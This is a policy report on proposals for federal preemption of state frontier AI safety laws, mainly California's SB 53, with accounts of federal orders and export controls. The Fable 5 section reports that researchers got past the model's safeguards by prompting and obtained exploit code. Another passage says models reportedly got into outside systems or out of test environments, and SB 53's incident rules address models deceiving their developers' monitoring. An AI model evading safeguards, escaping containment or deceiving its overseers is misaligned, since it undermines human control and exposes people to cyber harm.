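# What federal preemption would mean for frontier AI safety regulation

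## What federal preemption is and which laws are at stake

Federal preemption means that federal law overrides state law on the same matter. In the United States, the federal government and the states can usually regulate the same industry, and often both do. Banks and drug companies, for example, must follow federal law as well as the laws of the states where they do business. Preemption applies when federal and state rules conflict, or when Congress decides that states should not regulate a matter.

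Federal preemption has become a central question in American AI policy because three states, California, New York and Illinois, have enacted safety laws for the most powerful AI models while Congress has enacted none. The state laws require developers to publish their plans for handling catastrophic risk and to report dangerous incidents to a government office. Members of Congress and the White House have proposed several ways of overriding such laws, some of which would substitute federal safety rules while others would override the state laws without replacing them.

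### How preemption works

The Supremacy Clause, in Article VI of the Constitution, makes the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties "the supreme Law of the Land" and requires state judges to follow them over conflicting state law. Courts recognize three forms of preemption under it. Express preemption occurs when a federal statute explicitly overrides certain state laws. Conflict preemption occurs, even without such language, when a company cannot obey both federal and state law or when the state law obstructs what Congress set out to do. Field preemption occurs when federal regulation of a subject is so thorough that courts infer Congress left the states no room to regulate it.

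Bills from the past year cover the whole range of preemption. Andy Jung, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, describes three in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (2026). A House draft would expressly preempt state regulation of AI model development, and a draft from Senator Marsha Blackburn would preempt state laws that conflict with its provisions. A bill from Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell would codify the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, and have it help federal agencies develop voluntary best practices. Jung expects this to let the agencies occupy the whole field and so preempt state AI laws by implication. That seems unlikely, because courts usually infer an occupied field from dense, binding regulation, and these practices would be voluntary.

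Courts may find that a federal law preempts state law even where Congress never said so, which is why so much of the debate is about language limiting preemption. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants any preemption confined to the specific function Congress has chosen to take over, such as testing models for catastrophic risk. It argues that no one should read federal law as implicitly displacing state law outside that function.

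Who can preempt state law is also in dispute. The privacy group EPIC holds that neither a president nor an agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). That is the standard view of an executive order with no statute behind it. The claim is too broad for agencies, because a valid federal regulation can displace state law just as a statute can, provided Congress has given the agency the authority to issue it.

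### Ceilings, floors and the clauses that make them

To see how the drafting choices work, suppose a state requires AI developers to report a serious safety incident within 72 hours, and Congress then passes a law requiring them to report it to a federal office within 15 days.

If the federal statute doesn't mention state law, the two deadlines can probably coexist, because a developer can obey both by filing with the state on the third day and with the federal government by the fifteenth. To escape the state rule, a company would have to persuade a court that the shorter deadline obstructs Congress's purpose or that Congress has occupied the field.

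Congress can remove the doubt by making the federal rule either a floor, which lets states require more, or a ceiling, which forbids them to. Under a floor, the 72-hour rule stands, but under a ceiling the developer has 15 days everywhere in the country.

A federal bill creates a ceiling through its preemption clause, which bars states from making or enforcing certain laws. Small differences in the clause's wording can determine whether a state law survives. For example, a clause that bars state laws "on the reporting of AI safety incidents" would plainly end the 72-hour rule. If the clause instead barred state laws "on the development of AI models", it would likely lead to a lawsuit, because many incidents happen after a developer has released the model, and a state could argue that its reporting rule has nothing to do with development.

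A savings clause lists state laws that the federal statute leaves alone. In the example, it might preserve state laws that require companies to tell customers when their personal data is stolen. If thieves took both a model and the customer records stored beside it, the developer would no longer have to send the state a 72-hour safety report but would still have to notify its customers. Savings clauses give less protection than they appear to. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a case about airbags, the Supreme Court held that ordinary conflict preemption still applied despite a savings clause.

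Finally, a federal law may include a sunset, a date on which a provision expires unless renewed. Preemption makes a state law unenforceable without repealing it, so if the preemption clause had a three-year sunset, the state could normally enforce the 72-hour rule again after three years. If instead the federal reporting duty expired after three years and the preemption clause did not, developers would not have to report to anyone. Congress could also produce that result immediately by preempting state reporting rules without enacting a federal one.

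The invented deadlines are close to real ones. New York's law gives developers 72 hours to report, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. California's law allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent public threat, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. A June 2026 federal draft set the same two deadlines as California for reports to CAISI, according to the summary that Jay Obernolte's office published.

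### The three state laws

States have introduced hundreds of AI bills on many subjects. This report concerns frontier safety laws, which address catastrophic risk from frontier models. These laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose AI model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations in total. Legislators use the amount of computation as a rough guide to how capable a model is likely to be.

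Each law defines catastrophic risk as a risk of mass death or injury, or of about $1 billion in damage. According to CSIS, the casualty thresholds in state bills range from 50 to 100 deaths. The harm must also arise in specific ways. All the state bills that CSIS compared cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, cyberattacks, and serious crimes that an AI system commits with minimal human control, and most also cover loss of control over the system. Biased hiring software and deepfakes fall outside these laws, but other state laws address them, and some preemption proposals would override those laws too.

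The heavier duties fall on large frontier developers, but the laws define "large" differently. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* reports that Illinois sets the threshold at $500 million in annual gross revenue. The main House bill, the FRONTIER Act, counts a developer as large if it has revenue above $50 million and spends at least $1 billion on AI development, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office. A company with $100 million in revenue and $2 billion in AI development spending would be large under the House bill but not under the Illinois law. Replacing a state law with a federal one can therefore change which companies have a duty, even if the duty itself stays the same.

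Only California's law is in force. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Center Forward, 2026).

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the agreement that the legislature would amend it, a New York practice called a chapter amendment. She signed the amendment, which finalized the law, on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

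Illinois came third, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. The act also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but large developers' duties on safety frameworks and audits begin on 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

If Congress enacted a federal ceiling before the end of December 2026, it could stop two of the three laws before anyone had to comply with them. A preemption clause can also cover future state laws, including any that result from similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

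Supporters of preemption mostly argue that having many different rules is a burden. In November 2025, President Trump called for one federal standard in place of a patchwork of 50 state regimes. This complaint has some force for AI law as a whole, but it is weaker for frontier safety laws, which Davis Wright Tremaine's lawyers call substantially harmonized and treat as a de facto national standard. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) likewise describes the three laws as essentially a national framework. But only Illinois requires outside audits of large developers, and a fourth state would not have to copy the first three. The CSIS study instead presents the variety among state laws as a test of different approaches, in which the heaviest have failed and Congress could build on those that survived.

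### The attempts so far

The main attempts at preemption, up to early December 2026, are these:

- 1 July 2025: the Senate voted 99–1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, as reported in The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025).
- 11 December 2025: President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes.
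- 20 March 2026: the White House published a legislative framework asking Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose undue burdens.
- 4 June 2026: Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act with a three-year preemption of state laws, as covered in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).
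- 23 July 2026: Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act, announced in Jay Obernolte's office's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).
- September 2026: Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a safety bill that would override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.
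- 19 November 2026: revisions to the FRONTIER Act in the House moved it from a ceiling on state rules to a floor.

Until November, the proposals in Congress had been getting narrower. Before the Senate vote of July 2025, Cruz and Blackburn agreed to cut the moratorium to five years and exempt some laws, including those on children's online safety, according to Axios' *Blackburn, Cruz reach AI pause deal* (2025). The draft of the Great American AI Act shortened the period to three years and covered only laws on model development. Its sponsors then narrowed the preemption again for the FRONTIER Act, according to a statement carried by Capitol Releases.

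Narrowing the proposals did not make the frontier laws safer, though. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the June draft's language could have covered all three, and Trahan's office named SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of laws the July clause targeted. As the sponsors gave up preempting other AI laws, frontier safety laws became the main ones they still sought to preempt.

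As of 5 December 2026, no federal statute preempts the frontier safety laws. The executive order is an instruction to agencies, and the White House framework is a request to Congress. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed the FRONTIER Act as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Senate talks had stalled by the end of that month, Cruz and Klobuchar said in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session between the November election and the start of the new Congress in January. Bills that have not passed by then lapse and must be reintroduced.

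The preemption proposals differ in how long they would last, which laws they cover and whether they contain any safety rules of their own. Assessing any one of them therefore requires knowing which state duties it would remove and what would replace them.

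## Where catastrophic-risk rules have come from since 2023

How much preemption would take away depends partly on what federal rules already exist. Brookings calls California the test bed for governing frontier models, and supporters of the state laws often claim more broadly that states have been the main source of rules on catastrophic AI risk. State and federal governments have announced many measures since 2023, but most impose no obligations. On 5 December 2026, California's SB 53 was the only measure in force that legally bound developers and addressed catastrophic risk.

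### Federal orders, agreements and bills

The first binding rule was a federal one, *Executive Order 14110*, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2023. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets a president demand information from industry for national defense. Any company training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations had to tell the Commerce Department about the training run and how it protected the model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training. It also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw out dangerous behavior such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. These reports were not public.

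The department began collecting reports in early 2024. That September it proposed a rule to make them quarterly but never finalized it. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office, as Mondaq notes, so the reporting duty lasted less than fifteen months. But the state frontier safety laws took their computing threshold from the order, according to CSIS.

The Biden administration also created the AI Safety Institute, a testing body inside the Commerce Department, in November 2023. The institute could not compel developers to cooperate, so it relied on voluntary agreements. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let it test their models before release. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. CSIS sees the new name as part of a wider retreat from the word "safety", since Britain also renamed its AI Safety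 Institute the AI Security Institute. Testing still expanded under the new name, and by mid-2026 CAISI had added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, though developers can still decline to sign.

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which is much stricter than any state law. The bill, which has not passed, would require developers of the most advanced systems to put them through an Energy Department testing program before release. Developers that released a system without taking part would be fined at least $1 million a day.

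The Trump administration came into office opposed to new AI rules, but by spring 2026 it was reconsidering. In April Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. According to CSIS, National Economic Council director Kevin Hassett then said that the administration was studying an order to keep such models off the market until they had been proven safe. Trump was due to sign a draft order on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

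On 2 June Trump signed a weaker version, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Developers may choose to give the government access to an advanced model for a 30-day review before release. The law firm Alston & Bird notes that the order expressly disclaims any authority to create licensing, preclearance or permitting requirements for AI models. The reviews also cover less than the state frontier safety laws do. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) describes a program led by the National Security Agency to evaluate models' offensive cyber capabilities, and these are only one of the dangers those laws address.

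A White House official said the detailed framework for these reviews was complete by its August deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The White House had no plans to publish it, Fortune (2026) reported. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing people briefed on the framework, reported that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, does not clearly define "state-of-the-art", and leaves out open models. Outsiders have no official text to check these details against.

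### The export controls on Fable 5

Ten days after signing an order that disclaimed licensing, the administration in effect imposed a license requirement on one company, Anthropic. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's account. On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model: Claude Fable 5, with strong safeguards, for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for a small group of trusted partners working on cyber defense. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to get around Fable 5's safeguards through prompting. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

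On 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to both models for foreign nationals inside and outside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably verify users' nationality in real time, so it shut the models off for everyone.

The government did not publish the order or name its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely authority. That statute lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately, through an "is informed" letter, that it needs a license for an activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. Export law also treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States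 as an export, which is how a trade rule could apply to people inside the country.

Just Security calls the order's breadth unprecedented, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the order as the first known American use of export controls of this kind. At the end of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department had written a broader export rule, the "AI diffusion" rule, which would have controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models. In May 2025, before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would rescind it.

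The Fable order lasted 18 days, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reported that it blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. On 26 June the government let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that a license was "no longer required" for either model, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Public access to Fable 5 returned the next day.

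Whether the danger justified the order is disputed. Anthropic found that several less capable models, including one from OpenAI, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, but the government has not published its case, so there is little evidence to weigh against it. Just Security reports speculation that the government singled the company out, since the Department of War had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February.

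Lutnick said afterwards in a post that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Licensing agencies give approval, and Bullock calls the episode a de facto licensing regime. The federal government also put pressure on OpenAI, asking it to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026).

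### The September accord

After that the administration returned to voluntary measures. On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (the parent of xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. Some of the companies had recently disclosed that their models had got into outside systems or out of their test environments.

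*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Each company should monitor its models for dangers, including cyber, biological and chemical ones, and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An independent outside auditor should then assess the controls, and a committee of independent directors should oversee the whole arrangement. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves.

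The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House published some after a meeting with the companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

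On paper, this resembles the outside audits that Illinois will require from 2028, and it would start sooner. But a company that misses a date would not be breaking the law, although the Federal Trade Commission could in principle pursue a company that deceived the public about keeping its promise. The accord also covers only the companies that signed it. Microsoft did not sign, although Brookings lists it among the five to eight companies that SB 53 covers.

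### From SB 1047 to three state laws

The states' first serious attempt at catastrophic-risk rules, California's SB 1047, passed both houses of the legislature in August 2024 but did not become law. The bill, by state senator Scott Wiener, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety protocol before training, keep the ability to shut the model down completely, and hire outside auditors every year. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling mass casualties or comparable harm, and it would have let the state attorney general sue violators. It also put duties on the auditors and on companies that rent out computing power.

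Much of the industry opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that the federal government, not California, should make rules on models with national security implications. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by their size and cost, when smaller, more specialized models could be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in high-risk settings. But he did not agree that regulation should be left to the federal government, and wrote in his veto message that a California-only approach might well be warranted, especially if Congress did not act.

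Newsom then commissioned an expert report, published in June 2025, which recommended transparency as the starting point. Wiener wrote a lighter bill, SB 53, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. SB 53 keeps the 10^26 threshold, so it is open to much the same objection about size that Newsom raised against SB 1047. The larger change was to developers' duties. SB 53 dropped the shutdown requirement, which CSIS found in none of the later bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York.

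New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, while Congress was still debating the moratorium on state AI laws, and the Illinois legislature had approved SB 315 by June 2026. Both governors signed the bills after Trump's December 2025 order against such laws. Brookings had left open whether federal threats would deter states, but they did not deter New York or Illinois.

Two more bills follow the same pattern. Michigan's HB 4668 would require outside audits, while Massachusetts' S. 2630 would only make developers disclose whether they used outside evaluators. Both were still pending in June 2026, when CSIS finished its comparison and judged the Michigan bill far from final approval. Either bill will lapse if it has not passed when its legislature begins a new two-year session in January 2027.

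### Binding rules by venue

The table applies the three questions to each of these measures. "Would be" marks a bill that never became law.

| Measure | Made or proposed by | Binding? | Catastrophic risk? | In force on 5 December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty in Executive Order 14110 (2023) | President Biden | Yes | Yes | No, revoked January 2025 |
| AI Safety Institute and CAISI testing agreements (from 2024) | Commerce Department and developers | No | Yes | Yes, as voluntary agreements |
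| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | US senators | Would be | Yes | No, not passed |
| Pre-release reviews under the June 2026 order | President Trump | No | In part, mainly cyber | Yes, as a voluntary program |
| Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June 2026) | Commerce Department | Yes, on one company | In part, mainly cyber | No, lifted after 18 days |
| White House accord (September 2026) | President Trump and six companies | No | Yes | Yes, as a voluntary pledge |
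| SB 1047 (2024) | California legislature | Would be | Yes | No, vetoed |
| SB 53 (2025) | California | Yes | Yes | Yes, since 1 January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (2025, amended 2026) | New York | Yes | Yes | No, starts 1 January 2027 |
| SB 315 (2026) | Illinois | Yes | Yes | No, starts 1 January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |
| HB 4668 and S. 2630 | Michigan and Massachusetts legislators | Would be | Yes | No, pending in June 2026 |

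Governments have adopted five binding measures, two federal and three state. Both federal measures have ended. All three state laws survive, but only California's is in force so far. If Congress does nothing before the new year, all three state laws will then be in force, and there will still be no binding federal rules.

States have therefore been the main venue for passing statutes, but not for exercising power over AI developers, because the strongest action anyone has taken against a frontier model was federal. The Commerce Department pulled Anthropic's Fable 5 from the market within three days of its release. SB 53 required Anthropic to publish a transparency report when it released the model, but it gives no state office the power to pull a model from the market.

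A general statutory duty applies to every developer above a threshold, on terms a company can read before it starts training, and lasts until a legislature repeals it or Congress preempts it. States have created such duties. Case-by-case power over a particular model, by contrast, has so far come from federal national security statutes, and states have no equivalent. The government can use this power quickly and in secret, and can reverse its decisions just as quickly. Bullock criticizes the Fable decision because officials had to improvise with legally doubtful authorities written for other purposes, without due process for the company. Just Security expects more one-off private directives unless the government is willing to consider broader safety rules. Anthropic, which had just received such a directive, called for "strong regulation" that would apply equally to all frontier developers.

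A preemption clause that displaced the state laws would leave the Commerce Department's export powers unchanged. If Congress didn't replace those laws, developers would have no general safety duties specific to frontier models, but any of them could still suddenly receive an order like the one of 12 June.

### Why the states went first

Deadlock in Congress is the usual explanation. Brookings attributes the stalled federal debate to disagreements over innovation, competitiveness and the reach of government. *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, late September 2026) reported that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the midterms was a relatively weak one on electricity costs. The deadlock left federal policy to presidents, who can act alone, but the next president can cancel their orders in a day, as happened to the 2023 reporting duty.

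California also has unusual leverage because most of the large AI companies operate there. Brookings argues that these companies are unlikely to keep different safety practices for different states, so a single state's law can set a national standard without other states' agreement.

But the states succeeded partly by asking for less. CSIS found that the proposals that became law mirror industry practice. Earlier versions of both SB 53 and the RAISE Act required outside evaluation, but legislators removed the requirement before the final text. So far, only Illinois has kept it.

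One objection to crediting the states at all is that their laws mostly repeat what companies had already promised. In 2023 leading developers committed to testing their models for dangerous misuse, and the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) records that they intended to keep these promises until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. Twenty companies have since signed the voluntary Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024, which included publishing safety frameworks. Brookings accepts that much of SB 53 codifies practices the major companies already claim to follow, and Anthropic endorsed the bill on the ground that it largely matched the company's own practices.

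The objection is mostly right about where the content came from. The companies wrote the first safety frameworks, and the Biden administration chose the computing threshold. The states added legal force. A company can quietly drop a voluntary promise, or never make one, but it cannot opt out of a statute that carries penalties. But legal force does not guarantee much substance. Bullock observes that xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a framework that describes its precautions only in general terms, and that California has no realistic way to make it publish the kind of detail its competitors do.

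## What California's SB 53 requires

SB 53 largely lets each large developer write its own safety rules, which the developer must by law publish and follow. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), also requires these developers to report on new models, risks from models used inside the company, and dangerous incidents.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, explains the reasoning behind the law. Companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own risk controls and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies check their claims. Legislators can then use the evidence to write better rules. But the act gives public bodies few tools for checking what companies claim.

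### Which companies it covers

A company becomes a frontier developer when it trains, or starts to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning done after the original training run, so a model that starts below the threshold can later cross it.

A frontier developer is also a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Affiliates include parent companies, so xAI has to count SpaceX's revenue as well as its own. The main duties divide as follows:

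| Duty | Who has it | When | Who receives the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a frontier AI framework | Large frontier developers | At all times, with a review at least once a year | The public |
| Publish a transparency report | All frontier developers, with more detail from large ones | On or before release of a new or substantially modified model | The public |
| Summarize assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | California's Office of Emergency Services |
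| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority in the 24-hour cases |

The act also forbids all frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and it protects certain employees who report dangers.

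By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the thresholds. It must follow any definition in federal law or regulation as far as that fits the purposes of SB 53. Only the legislature can change the thresholds.

### The frontier AI framework

A large frontier developer's framework must describe how the company approaches ten matters:

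- using national and international standards and industry best practices
- setting the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and testing for them
- reducing the risks that those tests reveal
- reviewing the tests and precautions before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company
- using outside parties to assess risks and precautions
- updating the framework
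- securing unreleased model weights
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
- governing the company internally so that staff carry out the framework
- managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. Like the other state bills, the act covers weapons, cyberattacks and serious crimes, but it also covers loss of control. It excludes lawful federal activity and declines in a company's share price.

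The law requires a company to describe its approach to each matter but lets it choose that approach. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill prescribes no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. A company could probably satisfy the item on outside assessors by explaining that it seldom uses them.

This is why Bullock's complaint about xAI's vague framework is hard to act on. The state can penalize a developer for failing to publish a "compliant document", and it might be able to use that power against a framework that skipped one of the ten matters. A framework with a general paragraph on each matter would be much harder to challenge.

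A developer can also change its framework at any time without approval, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. In July 2026, the public broadcaster KQED reported a warning from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, that many of them were quietly walking back safety commitments. SB 53 makes such changes harder to hide but doesn't prevent them.

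### Reports on new models and internal use

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. The report must give the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on them, the developer's website, and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under their frameworks. They can put all this in the system card, the technical document that companies usually publish with a model.

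Developers may redact trade secrets and information that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

A company doesn't need a transparency report for a model it uses only internally. Giving the model to an outside party mainly for development or evaluation doesn't count as release, so that doesn't trigger a report either. The state instead receives confidential summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, through an online portal described on the California Office of Emergency Services' *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page.

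The word "any" matters because the act sets no minimum standard for the assessments. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, warn that a reporting duty of this kind can reward a company for assessing risks less rigorously or not at all. California partly guards against this by requiring developers to describe in their frameworks how they assess internal risks, and to follow those frameworks.

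### Incident reports

SB 53 counts four kinds of event as critical safety incidents:

- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- deception by a frontier model to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it.

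Under SB 53, deception by a model is the only kind of incident that developers must report before anyone has been harmed. If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of the most capable American model, the developer would not have to report the theft unless it caused death or injury.

The report can be very short. It must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use. Cal OES must review it, but the act gives the office no power to demand more. Arnold and Llerena recommend that agencies have investigative powers and the authority to write more detailed reporting rules.

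State officials may forward incident reports to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies or the federal government. The act has no similar provision for the internal-use summaries, although these may contain the earliest signs of a national security problem. Both the reports and the summaries are exempt from California's public records law. The public will see only anonymized, combined information about incidents, in annual reports that begin in January 2027.

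### Penalties and missing powers

Only the state attorney general can seek penalties, by suing in civil court. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million for each one. A large developer can face a penalty if it fails to publish or send a required document, fails to report an incident, makes a prohibited false statement or does not follow its own framework. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue. The act does not specify whether a breach that lasts for months counts as one violation or many.

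The act's civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers. A startup with $300 million in revenue that trained a model above the computing threshold would have to report a critical safety incident, but the act sets no civil penalty for failing to do so.

No operative provision of SB 53 sets a level of safety that a model must reach. The text doesn't support Brookings's description of the law's catastrophic-risk standard as a duty of care that regulators and courts can evaluate. "Due care" appears only in the legislature's opening findings, which impose no obligations. No state office can use the act to delay a release or order a model's withdrawal. A developer could publish an assessment showing that its model posed a catastrophic risk and release it anyway without violating SB 53, provided its framework allowed this. It could still face lawsuits under other laws, which the act leaves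 intact.

Critics think this makes the law too weak to copy nationally. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) argues that SB 53 makes companies disclose what they intend to do, but that catastrophic risk calls for verified compliance. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicted that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. By contrast, AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up.

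### How SB 53 treats local and federal rules

SB 53 itself preempts any rule that a California city, county or local agency adopted on or after 1 January 2025 specifically to regulate how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. San Francisco could not, for example, require OpenAI to hire a safety auditor. The preemption is narrow, since it leaves local rules on other uses of AI in place.

The act lets developers follow a federal incident-reporting rule in place of the state one if Cal OES has designated it. Cal OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that aims to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk and has reporting standards substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. The federal rule need not require any report to California. A developer that wants to use it must declare this to Cal OES, and California then treats the developer as complying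 with the state's reporting section to the extent that the developer meets the federal standard. If the federal rule stops meeting the conditions for designation, Cal OES must withdraw the designation.

Suppose CAISI published voluntary guidance that met the conditions and set a 15-day reporting deadline, and Cal OES designated it. A large developer could then send its reports only to the federal government. But failing to follow the designated guidance would violate state law, so California's attorney general could seek a penalty for a late report even though the guidance was voluntary.

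This route would remove much of the burden of duplicate reporting without preempting state law. California decides whether the federal rule is an adequate replacement, a decision Congress would make under a federal ceiling. The route covers only incident reports, so a developer can't use it to replace its framework, transparency reports or internal-use summaries. It is also of little use so far, because no federal law in force on 5 December 2026 specifically required frontier developers to report such incidents.

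SB 53 also states that it does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it. That adds little to the Supremacy Clause, but the act has a severability clause, which keeps the rest of a law in force if a court strikes down part of it. A federal statute that displaced only the framework duty would therefore leave the incident-reporting duty in force.

The other provision suspends SB 53 to the extent that it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. If a defense contract barred a company from disclosing anything about a classified model, the company could leave that model out of its reports to California. A federal agency could therefore release one company from a state duty without Congress acting. The word "strictly" probably limits the exception to cases where the company cannot honor both the contract and the law.

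### The record since January 2026

Several of the largest developers published frameworks before SB 53 required them to. OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so before the law existed, and Anthropic published one for the new law in December 2025. It is harder to establish whether companies follow their frameworks. At a hearing on 10 August 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

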